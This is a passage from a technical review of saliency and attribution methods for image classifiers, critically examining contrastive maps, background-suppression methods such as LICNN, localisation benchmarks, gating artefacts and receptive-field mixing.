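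The contrastive maps found what makes the classifier choose one species over another, and that need not be part of the bird. In one picture, the map for the top species gave heavy weight to a few background spots. Eriksson and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may be using pixels outside the object.

### Comparing maps across classes

Subtraction deletes evidence that two classes share, even when it separates both of them from everything else. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me!*, try to keep such evidence by comparing several finished maps pixel by pixel. They leave the classifier and its backward pass alone. For a chosen set of classes, they compute one map per class with any gradient-based method. At each pixel they then apply a softmax across the maps:

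M(dog) = e^(h(dog)/0.1) / Σ e^(h(k)/0.1)

where h is the pixel's value in a class's map. The pixel keeps the value h(dog) · M(dog) if M(dog) exceeds an equal share, 1 divided by the number of classes, by more than 0.01. Otherwise it becomes zero.

Suppose a pixel on the fur has the value 0.9 for "dog", 0.9 for "cat" and 0 for "stove". M(dog) is 0.50, which is above an equal share of one third, so the pixel stays in the dog map with a value of 0.45. Without "stove" in the set, M(dog) is still 0.50, but an equal share is now also 0.50, so the pixel is removed. Whether shared evidence stays in the map therefore depends on which classes the user includes. Walter and colleagues suggest using the classes that matter for the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or just the most and least probable classes. Background can also stay in the map. For example, a lawn pixel with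 values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the same three classes has a value of 0.13 in the dog map.

The gains were largest on artificial grids of four ImageNet pictures, where the map for a class should fall on the quarter that contains it. With a ResNet-50 classifier, the correct quarter's share of the map rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.35 to 0.89 for Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back. The comparison set consisted of exactly the four classes in the grid, so the procedure was given the correct competing classes in advance. On ordinary photographs with several objects, the share on the target object rose by only 0.04 on average over five methods, and the maps covered less of the object.

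Walter and colleagues also restored the highest-scoring pixels to a blurred picture step by step and measured how quickly the classifier recovered its prediction. Their procedure changed the results by only 0.01 or 0.02 for ResNet-50 and worsened several for a vision transformer, a classifier that doesn't use convolutions. They attribute the losses to the narrower maps. For a picture of a coffee mug, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass", while the compared map for "coffee mug" emphasised the handle. The rest of the mug is also evidence of a mug, but it is almost equally strong evidence of a beer glass.

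The revised 2026 paper, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures and reports up to twofold improvements. It identifies using class scores as a main cause of unspecific maps. Such maps seem to be common. *CASE* (2025) tested five widely used methods and found that most failed to distinguish between competing classes, even unrelated ones. To correct this, *CASE* subtracts the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network often confuses it with.

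### Rules that push the background down

Contrast doesn't remove the background, so some methods add a rule meant to remove it. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, filter the backward signal by how often neurons are active. For each class, they run labelled pictures through the network and record which neurons in a deep layer are above zero. They average these records into a class vector whose entries are roughly proportional to each neuron's activation rate. The backward signal passes through a neuron in VGG-16's last pooling layer only if the signal and the neuron's output are both positive and the neuron's entry in the class vector exceeds 0.5. The filter acts only at this layer, so one backward pass is enough.

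Taken literally, the threshold would block nearly all of the layer's 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 neurons. Gu and Tresp define the class vector as having length 1, so the squares of its entries add up to 1 and at most three entries can exceed 0.5. Presumably the threshold applies to the activation rates themselves, which would keep neurons that are active in more than half of the class's pictures.

Under that reading, the filter removes whatever is unusual for the class. It would remove neurons that respond to a parked car behind a cow, but keep those that respond to grass if most of the cow pictures show grass. It would also remove a neuron that responds to a rare but telling feature of the cow. If the vector has a separate entry for each location, it also reflects where photographers usually place cows, so the filter favours the middle of the picture.

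The blocked neurons also affect the classifier's output. In a related test, Gu and Tresp applied such a filter to the forward pass, at the first layer after the convolutional part of the network. Over 50,000 pictures, the correct class's probability rose by 0.19 on average, while a random filter of the same size had almost no effect. The neurons outside the filter had evidently been lowering the probability, which a map made by blocking their backward signals can't show.

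Relative Sectional Propagation goes further by giving unwanted regions negative values. Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, object that contrastive maps still assign scores to the background and watermarks. They call those regions irrelevant without measuring whether the classifier relies on them. Their method has three main steps.

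1. At the last convolutional layer, multiply each neuron's output by the average gradient of its channel, set negative results to zero and scale the highest value to 1. Do this for the target class and for each "hostile" class, normally the other classes predicted for the picture. Multiply the target's values by the number of hostile classes and subtract the hostile values.
2. At each location, add up the channels and delete every channel whose sign differs from that of the sum. Then scale the values so that the positive total is twice the negative one.
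3. Pass positive and negative values down separately. At each layer, double all values and subtract an equal amount from every active neuron, so that the overall total stays the same. Repeat from the deletion in step 2 down to the first layer.

The subtraction in step 1 removes shared evidence, as in the other contrastive methods. The equal subtraction in step 3, which Nam and colleagues call uniform shifting, lowers the background. For example, suppose a layer has 100 active neurons whose values sum to 1. Twenty neurons on the dog have 0.035 each, or 0.7 together, and 80 on the lawn have 0.00375 each, or 0.3 together. The rule doubles every value, then subtracts 0.01 from each. The dog's total rises to 1.2 and the lawn's falls to −0.2. The lawn supplied 30 per cent of the positive evidence but now looks like evidence against the class, because its share was spread thinly over many neurons.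 The sum is still 1, so checking it would not reveal the change.

Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, developed this into a method now called Attribution Equilibrium. It starts just before the network's average-pooling layer, again with outputs times average gradients, but keeps the negative values and needs no list of hostile classes. It scales the positive and negative totals to equal size and then multiplies the positive part by γ, a number between 1 and 2 that the user chooses. For each layer below, it adds up four terms:

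- positive and negative values, shared out according to the neurons' outputs and the absolute size of their weights
- extra positive values for active neurons, however weakly active they are
- negative values for inactive neurons
- an equal subtraction from the neurons, as in Relative Sectional Propagation

An inactive neuron outputs zero and contributes nothing to the class score. Nam and Lee reason that such neurons are the least relevant to the decision, and so assign them negative values. But a negative value suggests that the neuron provided evidence against the class, and irrelevance would only justify a value of zero.

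The inactive neurons add little, according to tests that left out parts of the rule. With VGG-16 on a standard collection of photographs, the first term alone put the map's peak on the object in 83.9 per cent of cases. Adding the equal subtraction raised this to 87.2 per cent. Adding the two terms for active and inactive neurons did not raise it further, but it did improve the result on difficult pictures by 1.6 points. Those two terms alone reached 84.3 per cent, although they do not depend on how strongly each neuron responded.

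In the finished maps for the same collection, Attribution Equilibrium gave positive values to about 12 per cent of the pixels, compared with 36 per cent for Relative Sectional Propagation. Much of this compactness comes from the subtraction and from γ, which Nam and Lee intend users to adjust as they prefer. Lowering γ concentrates the positive values in a smaller area without changing the classifier or its scores.

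## Do the maps land on the object, and what does that prove?

Most published evidence for suppression methods comes from comparing their maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn, a common practice for attribution methods. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that most attribution methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important. Researchers instead check the finished maps, either against the content of the picture or by altering the regions that the maps mark.

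### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game together with Excitation Backprop. The experimenter picks a class present in the picture, computes the map for that class and finds the point with the highest value. The map scores a hit if this point falls on any marked object of the class. Zhang and colleagues also count points within 15 pixels of an object, because some methods produce very coarse maps. They compute the hit rate for each class and average these rates. Because the class comes from the picture's true labels, a map can score a hit for "dog" even if the classifier did not recognise the dog.

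In 2018, Cao and colleagues tested LICNN on the 4,952 test pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with a box around each object. They also report results for a difficult subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is present. The table gives hit rates in per cent:

| Method | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | GoogLeNet, all | GoogLeNet, difficult |
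|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 69.5 | 42.6 |
| Gradient | 76.0 | 56.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 80.0 | 66.8 | 85.0 | 72.3 |
| LICNN | 85.3 | 70.0 | 87.9 | 75.7 |

Pointing at the centre of the image hits the object in 69.5 per cent of cases without using a classifier. With VGG-16, the gradient scores 6.5 points higher than this baseline and LICNN scores 15.8 points higher. On the difficult pictures, LICNN's lead over contrastive Excitation Backprop shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2, and LICNN's peak still misses the object about three times in ten.

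Inhibition may not explain all of LICNN's lead. The gradient baseline uses only the gradient at the pixels, while LICNN adds up gradients from all layers, and Cao and colleagues give no pointing score for the same sum without inhibition. The classifiers behind the two scores may also differ. The comparison figures for VGG-16 are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published two years earlier, so Cao and colleagues presumably copied them. Zhang and colleagues retrained only the output layer on the PASCAL pictures, while Cao and colleagues say they fine-tuned the model but don't say which layers.

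A map can also have a high hit rate while lying largely off the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, not including LICNN, on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The boxes in these pictures are so large that a random point hits one about 60 per cent of the time. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it had hit rates of at least 92 per cent. For some of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues then measured how much of the map's total lies within the object's exact outline, where a random map would have 18 per cent. None exceeded 60 per cent. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the box practically every time but had only 51 per cent of its total on the object. LICNN's published examples look compact enough to do much better, but a hit rate cannot confirm this because it depends only on where the map peaks.

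### Boxes and outlines

The feedback network's main test measures how well a box drawn from its map matches the box a person drew around the object. In 2015, Cao and colleagues ran it on GoogLeNet with about 50,000 ImageNet pictures and supplied the correct class for each. They drew the tightest box around the area that held 95 per cent of the map's total, and counted it as correct if it overlapped the human one by more than 50 per cent. The error rate was 38.8 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the ordinary gradient.

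About half of this gap depends on how one turns a map into a box. Zhang and colleagues repeated the gradient test on the same network but tuned the cut-off on separate pictures, and the gradient's error fell to 41.6 per cent. They took the feedback network's figure from the original paper, so tuning might lower that error too. The choice of classifier had a larger effect than the choice of method. With the older AlexNet, the feedback network's error was 49.6 per cent.

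For salient-object detection, Cao and colleagues did switch LICNN's inhibition off. They report the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that are on an object with the share of the object that the map marks. Higher is better. These are the results for ECSSD:

| Version | F-measure | Average error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition off | 0.477 | 0.396 |
| Smoothing and a threshold instead of inhibition | 0.748 | 0.302 |
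| Inhibition on, refinement off | 0.805 | 0.180 |
| Inhibition and refinement on | 0.831 | 0.129 |

Cao and colleagues do not say whether the first two versions include the refinement step that sharpens the finished map. Inhibition improves the scores considerably either way, but much of the improvement does not require competition between neighbours. The second version only smooths each grid of contribution weights and cuts it off at its mean, yet it achieves at least 55 per cent of LICNN's gain in F-measure on all four test collections, whether or not the refinement is counted. It helps less with the error per pixel, which it worsens on one collection.

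These scores are weak evidence of what the classifier used, because a program can find conspicuous objects without a classifier. The refinement step comes from a 2014 paper whose method, wCtr*, uses no neural network. On all four collections, wCtr* had a lower error per pixel than LICNN without refinement (0.171 against 0.180 on ECSSD), although its F-measure was lower on three.

Cao and colleagues claim that LICNN finds objects of classes on which the network never trained. The same benchmarks cannot settle this, because their averages do not separate trained classes from untrained ones. Their paper shows maps of a person, but these are for a "person" class, so they presumably come from the network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC, which has that class. Marcinek found people missing from maps made with an ImageNet network, which has no such class. A salient-object benchmark would count each missing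 person as an error, but the map may still describe the classifier correctly, since a network never trained to identify people may make little use of them.

### A second look at the cropped object

One of the feedback network's results concerns the classifier's predictions, so it seems more relevant to isolation. Cao and colleagues classified each picture at 224 × 224 pixels and drew a box for each of the five most probable classes. They then cropped the picture to each box, classified the five crops, and ranked the 25 labels by confidence. GoogLeNet's top-1 error, the share of pictures for which its top prediction is wrong, fell from 32.28 to 30.49 per cent, and its top-5 error fell from 11.75 to 10.46 per cent.

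This gain doesn't by itself show that the background had been misleading the classifier, because cropping changes the object's size and sharpness as well as removing background. The crops came from the full-resolution pictures, which Cao and colleagues give as 375 × 500 pixels. An object 100 pixels wide in a picture 500 pixels wide shrinks to 45 pixels in the first pass, while a tight crop enlarges it to 224. The cropped object is therefore five times as wide as in the first pass, with more than twice as much real detail across its width.

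The gain was largest for small objects, at almost 5 points where the object covered less than a fifth of the picture. That fits either explanation, because a crop around a small object removes the most background and also zooms in the most. Cao and colleagues emphasise resolution. Ranking the answers from five crops may also help, because it gives the classifier several attempts.

One could separate these effects by painting over the area outside each box without enlarging the object, or by enlarging crops from the 224-pixel version. Another control would use boxes of the same size in random places. Even if removing the background caused the gain, the result would support the boxes but not the scores inside them, because any program that draws similar boxes would produce the same gain.

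### Why a hit does not show isolation

Whether a map scores a hit depends only on where it peaks and where a person drew the box. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a correct map marks the road, which lowers its score against the car's box. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite error, where a map matches the human outline perfectly although the model relies on something outside that outline.

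How researchers interpret such maps can depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about six million stock photographs with some 18,000 tags, and its map for "father" falls mostly on a child. They take this as information about what the classifier has learned. Yet they count it as a failure when a map confuses skis with ski poles, as they do with the sink and its faucet.

Isolation is even harder to establish, because localisation scores don't measure how large a map's values are. In the two-by-two example, the dog contributed 5 on its own and 7 when the lawn was present. Maps that total 5 and 7 can peak at the same point on the dog, and both can have 100 per cent of their total there. A third map might put 5 on the dog and 2 on the lawn, which is what each adds to an empty picture. Only 71 per cent of that map's total is on the dog, so it ranks below the map with 7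 on the dog, even though 2 of that 7 depends on the lawn being present.

Localisation tests are more informative when we already know where the classifier's evidence lies, as with Yang and Kim's object classifier and Rao and colleagues' picture grids. Such tests can expose a poor method. Nishankar and colleagues recommend testing localisation against a known ground truth, partly because a standard faithfulness measure did not distinguish the methods in their benchmark (p = 0.57).

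That objection to the faithfulness measure is reasonable, but localisation still cannot replace the measure. For an ordinary photograph, we can establish how far the classifier relies on the object only by testing it on altered versions of the picture, and the same experiment can test the map directly.

Localisation and faithfulness scores diverged widely in Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans. Without the extra training objective, the map's peak landed on the tumour in only 7 per cent of pituitary cases, yet this class had the best results of the three on two of the faithfulness measures. When the researchers removed pixels in order of their scores on the map, the class's probability averaged 0.07 during the removal, compared with 0.36 for all classes together. The maps may therefore have marked what the network used, or any damage to the scan may lower this class's probability, since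 it also recovered slowly when the researchers restored the pixels.

Judging a blank background requires knowing both how much of the map lies outside the object and how much the outside affects the output. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) score the target and its surroundings separately for segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They replace the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels inside the target with an average value and record the relative drop in the class's probability there. Then they do the same with the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels outside the target. They define leakage as the size of the outside effect divided by the size of the inside effect.

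Sakib and colleagues describe leakage as attribution outside the target, but their formula measures the effect of covering the highest-ranked fifth of the pixels there. Even a map with almost no attribution outside the target has a highest-ranked fifth, and if the map is exactly zero outside, the choice of pixels is arbitrary. If covering the chosen pixels changes the output, they matter to the network, yet the map scores worse for ranking them highly.

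The outside effect can be large. For one gradient-based method on PASCAL VOC pictures, its average size was about 0.12, 0.27 and 2.57 on three networks. A probability can't drop by more than its full value, which is 1 on this scale, so an average of 2.57 means that covering part of the surroundings raised the target class's probability several times over in at least some pictures.

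## Is the network with neurons switched off still the one being explained?

The maps of LICNN and the feedback network come from a classifier with some of its neurons switched off. Strictly speaking, they describe this altered network, and applying them to the original network requires a further argument.

### Blank areas that the gates produce

In a response-based map from LICNN, a closed location adds 0 for its layer because LICNN has set its neurons to zero. This happens whether those neurons had supplied half of the original score or none of it, so the blank doesn't show how much they contributed in the original network.

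The same can happen in a gradient-based map. If a gate z multiplies a neuron's output x, the layers above receive zx. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to x is z times the gradient with respect to zx, so it is 0 when the gate is closed. The gradient with respect to zx can still be non-zero, because it measures how the score would change per unit of added activity. Cao and colleagues do not specify which of the two gradients LICNN uses.

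LICNN sets its gates from the first, unaltered pass, so a closed gate carries some information about the original network. But it shows only how the location's gradients compare with those of its neighbours, not how much the location contributed.

In the upper layers, the gradients that set LICNN's gates may be out of date. LICNN computes the gates for all layers from one backward pass and then applies them together, so when the second pass reaches a late layer, the locations switched off in earlier layers have already changed that layer's input. The feedback network, by contrast, recomputes its gradients in every round.

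### Weak evidence in many places

Suppose that a layer has 64 cells in an 8-by-8 grid, and that their contributions add up to the score for "dog". The dog covers four cells and the lawn covers the rest:

| | Cells | Contribution per cell | Total | Share of score | Total after a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| Lawn | 60 | 0.1 | 6 | 75% | 0 |
| Whole grid | 64 | – | 8 | 100% | 2 |

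A rule that keeps only cells above 0.2 leaves a map entirely on the dog, although the lawn supplied three quarters of the score. Each dog cell does matter more than any lawn cell, but the map misses the lawn's contribution because the threshold is applied to each cell separately, while the score depends on their sum.

LICNN's published formula has the same effect on this grid if each cell contains one neuron with an output of 1, so that its contribution equals its contribution weight. The squares of the 64 values add up to 1.6, so the L2 norm is 1.265. Dividing by it gives 0.079 for each lawn cell and 0.395 for each dog cell. The average term of the inhibition is at least 0.0867 on its own, so all 60 lawn cells close. The dog cells stay open because they have no stronger neighbours and their inhibition is at most 0.1. The feedback network with a λ of 0.2 also lowers the lawn gates, but only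 by 0.01 per round, so they would need 100 rounds to close, twice the published maximum.

One of Marcinek's test pictures may show this. It contains a golden retriever against a taxi, and VGG-16's five most probable classes were taxi, school bus, minivan, minibus and pickup. LICNN adds up the maps for these five classes, yet the sum marks the dog's head strongly and the taxi only faintly, even though the head is unlikely to be why the network favoured five vehicle classes. Marcinek suggests that lateral inhibition mainly keeps close clusters of neurons with a strong signal, and that it can weaken or suppress diffuse signals from the background. He did not measure the contributions, and the head could also stand out because a response-based map counts any strong response at an open location, whichever class it supports.

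### Maps for a "comic book"

The feedback network sets its gates to raise the score of a class that the user names, which need not be the class the classifier predicts. Cao and colleagues demonstrate this with a cluttered picture of several animals, which the unmodified VGG network and GoogLeNet both classified as "comic book". Feedback produced separate maps for panda, tiger, gorilla, lion and elephant, which Cao and colleagues used to locate each animal.

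This result is useful for finding the panda, but it doesn't explain why the networks answered "comic book". Suppose "comic book" scores 12 and "panda" scores 4, with 9 points from neurons that support "panda" and −5 from neurons that count against it. Switching off the second group raises the panda score to 9, and the map shows where those 9 points come from. But the 5 points against "panda" were part of the reason the network did not give that answer, and the gated network has lost them. In this simple case, the map would look identical if the evidence against "panda" had been 50 points, because it shows only what in the picture could support "panda".

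A search for a high class score can even find support for something that is not in the picture. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) searched for pixels that are enough to produce a class. They started from an empty image, restored parts of a photograph of an agama lizard, and obtained an explanation for "limousine" from VGG-16. The structures responsible were so faint that the researchers had to amplify the mask sevenfold to make them visible.

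Their remedy lets the explanation activate a neuron only if the original picture also activated it, and no more strongly. With this rule, the search still produced an explanation for "agama" but no longer for "limousine". The experiment changed pixels, so it does not prove that the feedback network has the same fault. That network's gates can only lower a neuron's output, but lowering one neuron's output can raise another's above its original level.

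### Silent neurons that become active

A neuron might receive 2 from the dog and −3 from the lawn. The sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. If a gate switches off the lawn's input, the sum becomes 2 and the neuron fires. It can then add to the attribution map and the class score, although it contributed nothing in the original forward pass.

Whether this is an error depends on what is being explained. A photograph of the same dog on a blank background might also activate the neuron. Its output would then be part of what the dog contributes without the lawn (the 5 in the two-by-two example), but it cannot help explain the original classification. Gating can also put a network into a state that no photograph would produce. In that case, the neuron's activity explains neither the original classification nor what the dog contributes without the lawn.

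Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the term "hidden pathway" for a part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output during an experiment. In one of their examples, the outputs of three ReLU neurons add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second neuron, and those from class B activate none. The researchers then shift the class B inputs by the average difference between the classes, a common way to test what a network represents. The score of one shifted input rises from 0 to 0.5, which switches it to class A, as the experimenter would expect. But all of the 0.5 comes from the third neuron, which no natural input activates. Someone who checked only the label would wrongly conclude that the shift had worked through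 the network's normal route.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, measured how often silent neurons enter an explanation of an image classifier. They examined pruning, the search for a small group of neurons that gives the same response as the full network. Earlier researchers had removed about 87 per cent of VGG-16's neurons in this way without changing its prediction, and took the remaining ones to be the critical pathway for the picture. Khakzar and colleagues object that an equal response does not show that the same neurons produced it. To demonstrate the problem, they wrote a greedy algorithm that looks for irrelevant pathways on purpose:

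1. Estimate each neuron's importance as the absolute value of its output times its gradient.
2. Remove the least important neurons, but spare those whose importance is exactly zero.
3. Repeat both steps on the reduced network until the desired share of neurons is left.

Inactive neurons have zero importance, so step 2 does not remove them. Removing active neurons then activates some of the inactive ones, which can become part of the final pathway. When the algorithm removed 90 per cent of VGG-16's neurons on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, about 69 per cent of the neurons it kept had been inactive in the original network.

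The algorithm was designed to fail, so this figure shows what the pruning objective permits rather than what usually happens. Distillation-guided routing, an existing method that learns a gate for every neuron, is a better guide to typical behaviour. It trains the gates to preserve the response while a penalty pushes them towards zero. When all gates started at 1, about 8 per cent of the neurons it kept had originally been inactive. With random starting values, the selected pathways matched the originally active neurons less closely.

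Neither figure applies directly to LICNN, which Khakzar and colleagues did not test. LICNN sets its gates in one step and does not try to preserve the response. But it measures contribution weights at the output of each ReLU, so even a neuron whose output is zero has a weight. If this is the highest weight among the channels at a location, a neuron that contributed nothing can keep the whole location open. Multiplying the weight by the output, as Khakzar and colleagues do, would prevent this.

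The 2015 feedback network runs the ReLUs again in every round, so inactive neurons can become active, but the 2018 version fixes each ReLU in its state from the first pass, so they stay inactive.

### Freezing neurons instead of switching them off

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing the pathway by each neuron's contribution to the original response, which they estimate in two ways. The quicker method multiplies the neuron's output by the gradient, as in the greedy algorithm. The slower method scales the neurons' outputs from zero up to their actual values in 50 steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the neuron's output. The result approximates the Shapley value. Both estimates are exactly 0 for a silent neuron, so it cannot enter the pathway as long as the cut-off is above 0.

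Khakzar and colleagues also replace each remaining neuron with a constant equal to its original output, instead of setting it to zero. Every layer then receives the same numbers as before, so no inactive neuron becomes active and the class score does not change. But a constant passes no gradient back, so the gradient that reaches the picture comes only through the chosen neurons. They call this the pathway gradient. They also prove that the frozen network is exactly linear in some small region around the picture, because the chosen neurons are all strictly above zero and a small enough change to the picture cannot switch any of them off.

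One way to see what a pathway contains is to generate images that maximise the response of the network restricted to it. For a picture of figs, with 98 per cent of the neurons left out, the images generated from the contribution-based pathways reproduced the figs. Most of the pruned pathways gave something like noise, although routing with gates that started at 1 did better.

They tested the maps in two further ways. One test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and records how much the output changes. The other removes the highest-ranked pixels, retrains the classifier on the damaged pictures and measures its accuracy. In both, lower is better. The figures are areas under the resulting curves:

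| Method | Low-ranked pixels removed, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, quick estimate | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, slower estimate | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

The pathway gradient clearly improves on the plain gradient and roughly matches Grad-CAM, which selects no pathway. This supports the maps, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from freezing neurons. Measuring that would require a comparison with maps computed from the same chosen neurons with the others set to zero. Khakzar and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they thought it made no sense to compute maps from the pruned pathways.

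Freezing does not solve the problem of weak, widespread evidence either. In the example with 64 cells, a pathway of the four strongest neurons freezes the other 60 at their original values. The score stays at 8, as in the original network, but the gradient passes only through the dog's cells, so the map is still blank on the lawn. The lawn's 6 points now come from frozen constants, so the map describes only part of the original network.

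### Reporting the change in output

Defenders of gating can reply that changing a network is a legitimate way to study cause and effect inside it. DeepMind (2018) describes experiments, inspired by neuroscience, in which researchers deleted neurons singly and in groups and measured the damage to the network's performance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did similar work in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and found that a neuron's selectivity for particular classes poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy but is a good predictor of its importance to individual classes.

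The reply is correct, but in these experiments the change in output is the result, and Cao and colleagues publish LICNN's maps without reporting that change. They would need to give the class score before and after gating, which takes little extra computation because LICNN already runs both forward passes. In the example with 64 cells, the score falls from 8 to 2, which shows that the closed neurons mattered. A score that stayed near 8 would mean that the altered network could produce about the same score without them. If the score rose, the closed neurons had probably counted against the class on balance. Gu and Tresp did report such a change for their class filter.

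The object's contribution is the gated score minus the score with every location closed. In the two-by-two example, the dog's contribution without the background was 6 − 1 = 5, so the gated score of 6 would have overstated it. Even this subtraction isolates the dog's contribution only if the neurons left open carry no information about the background.

A score can also stay the same while the network reaches it differently. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for maps that do well on the insertion test, which restores the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averages the class probability. On ImageNet with VGG-16, maps from the unrestricted search scored 0.729, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM. But neurons in the last feature layer deviated much more from their behaviour on the original pictures than they did with Grad-CAM, with a mean squared deviation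 of 3.62 against 0.76. The search also produced explanations for 94.7 per cent of completely black images, which contain nothing to explain.

Zhang and McMillan then added restrictions on the neurons, much as Wagner and colleagues had done:

| Restriction, VGG-16 | Insertion score | Deviation of neurons | Black images with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 3.62 | 94.7% |
| Active neurons must not weaken | 0.557 | 0.95 | 95.2% |
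| Silent neurons must not wake | 0.566 | 0.63 | 0.1% |

Preventing inactive neurons from activating was enough to stop nearly all the explanations of black images, while protecting active neurons did not help. Protecting active neurons did work on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, so the result depends on the architecture. LICNN usually runs on VGG-16 and has neither restriction, but it may be less prone to this failure because it does not optimise its gates to reach a high score. Zhang and McMillan treat preserved activity as a practical proxy for preserved computation.

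Optimisation seems to matter in other networks too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted artificial pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen then used a method that learns which direction in a model's internal activity to change to switch its answer between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways involved neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful changes worked mainly through those pathways.

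In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8 per cent of successful changes relied on neurons outside their normal range. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent in one task, when the method had to avoid the direction that normally carries the answer. An optimised change will therefore readily use a hidden pathway if one exists, but networks may differ a lot in how many they have. The check can also miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

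Grant and colleagues recommend comparing which ReLUs are active before and after an intervention. For LICNN, this would mean counting the neurons that are active in the second pass but were inactive in the first. Holding those neurons at zero in a third pass would then show how much of the gated score depends on them.

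## Does background information survive in the object's own neurons?

Even if a suppression method switched off every neuron at the lawn's positions and none at the dog's, the remaining score could still depend on the lawn. In the late layers of a typical classifier, a neuron's receptive field covers much of the picture, so neurons at the dog's positions in a feature map (the grid of values that a layer produces) can also respond to the lawn.

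### How far a neuron reaches in VGG-16

Each layer widens the receptive field by (kernel width − 1) × spacing, where the spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring neurons in the layer below. VGG-16's kernels are three wide, so each convolutional layer widens the field by twice the spacing. The convolutional layers form five blocks, each followed by a pooling layer that keeps the highest value in every 2-by-2 square. Each pooling layer widens the field by the spacing and doubles the spacing for the layers above.

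| Last convolutional layer of | Spacing | Receptive field (width) | Spread of influence (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Block 3 | 4 | 40 | 6.3 |
| Block 4 | 8 | 92 | 13.1 |
| Block 5 | 16 | 196 | 26.5 |

For the final row, the pooling layer after block 4 adds 8 to the 92, and three convolutional layers then add 32 each, which makes 196 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula. Their receptive-field library lists 212 pixels for VGG-16 because it includes the fifth pooling layer, which adds another 16. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the field of a neuron near the centre covers 77 per cent of the area. Even a corner neuron's field extends 106 pixels into the picture.

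The last column estimates the much smaller effective field, using the simplest case that Luo and colleagues analyse (equal weights and no ReLU) and treating pooling as averaging. Each layer adds (k² − 1)/12 × spacing² to the variance, where k is the width of its kernel or pooling square. In the last convolutional layer, about 95 per cent of the influence along either axis comes from a strip 106 pixels wide. Training may widen the strip, since Luo and colleagues found that effective fields grow as networks learn.

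On this estimate, a neuron at the centre of a dog that fills a square 112 pixels wide gets about 7 per cent of its influence from outside the dog. The share rises to about 45 per cent if the square is only 60 pixels wide, and to slightly more than half for a neuron on the edge of the larger square. The network's structure therefore allows a lot of information about the lawn to reach these neurons, but how much reaches them depends on the learned weights.

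### A lawn value that reaches the dog

A row of six positions is enough to show the mixing. The first three are lawn and the last three are dog. Each layer replaces every value with the sum of that value and its two neighbours, and positions beyond the ends count as zero.

| | Lawn | Lawn | Lawn | Dog | Dog | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
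| After layer 2 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2, lawn positions set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2, lawn removed from the input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

After one layer, the dog positions contain only the dog's value. In the second layer, the lawn's 4 reaches the first dog position and raises it from 2 to 6. Setting the lawn positions to zero afterwards does not remove that 4 from the dog position. The dog positions add up to 11, including 4 from the lawn, but a map that shows only those positions would attribute all 11 to the dog.

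Information also moves from the dog to the lawn positions. The third lawn position ends at 9, and 1 of that comes from the dog. Switching off the lawn positions therefore leaves some of the lawn's information in the result and removes some of the dog's.

### What gating every layer can block

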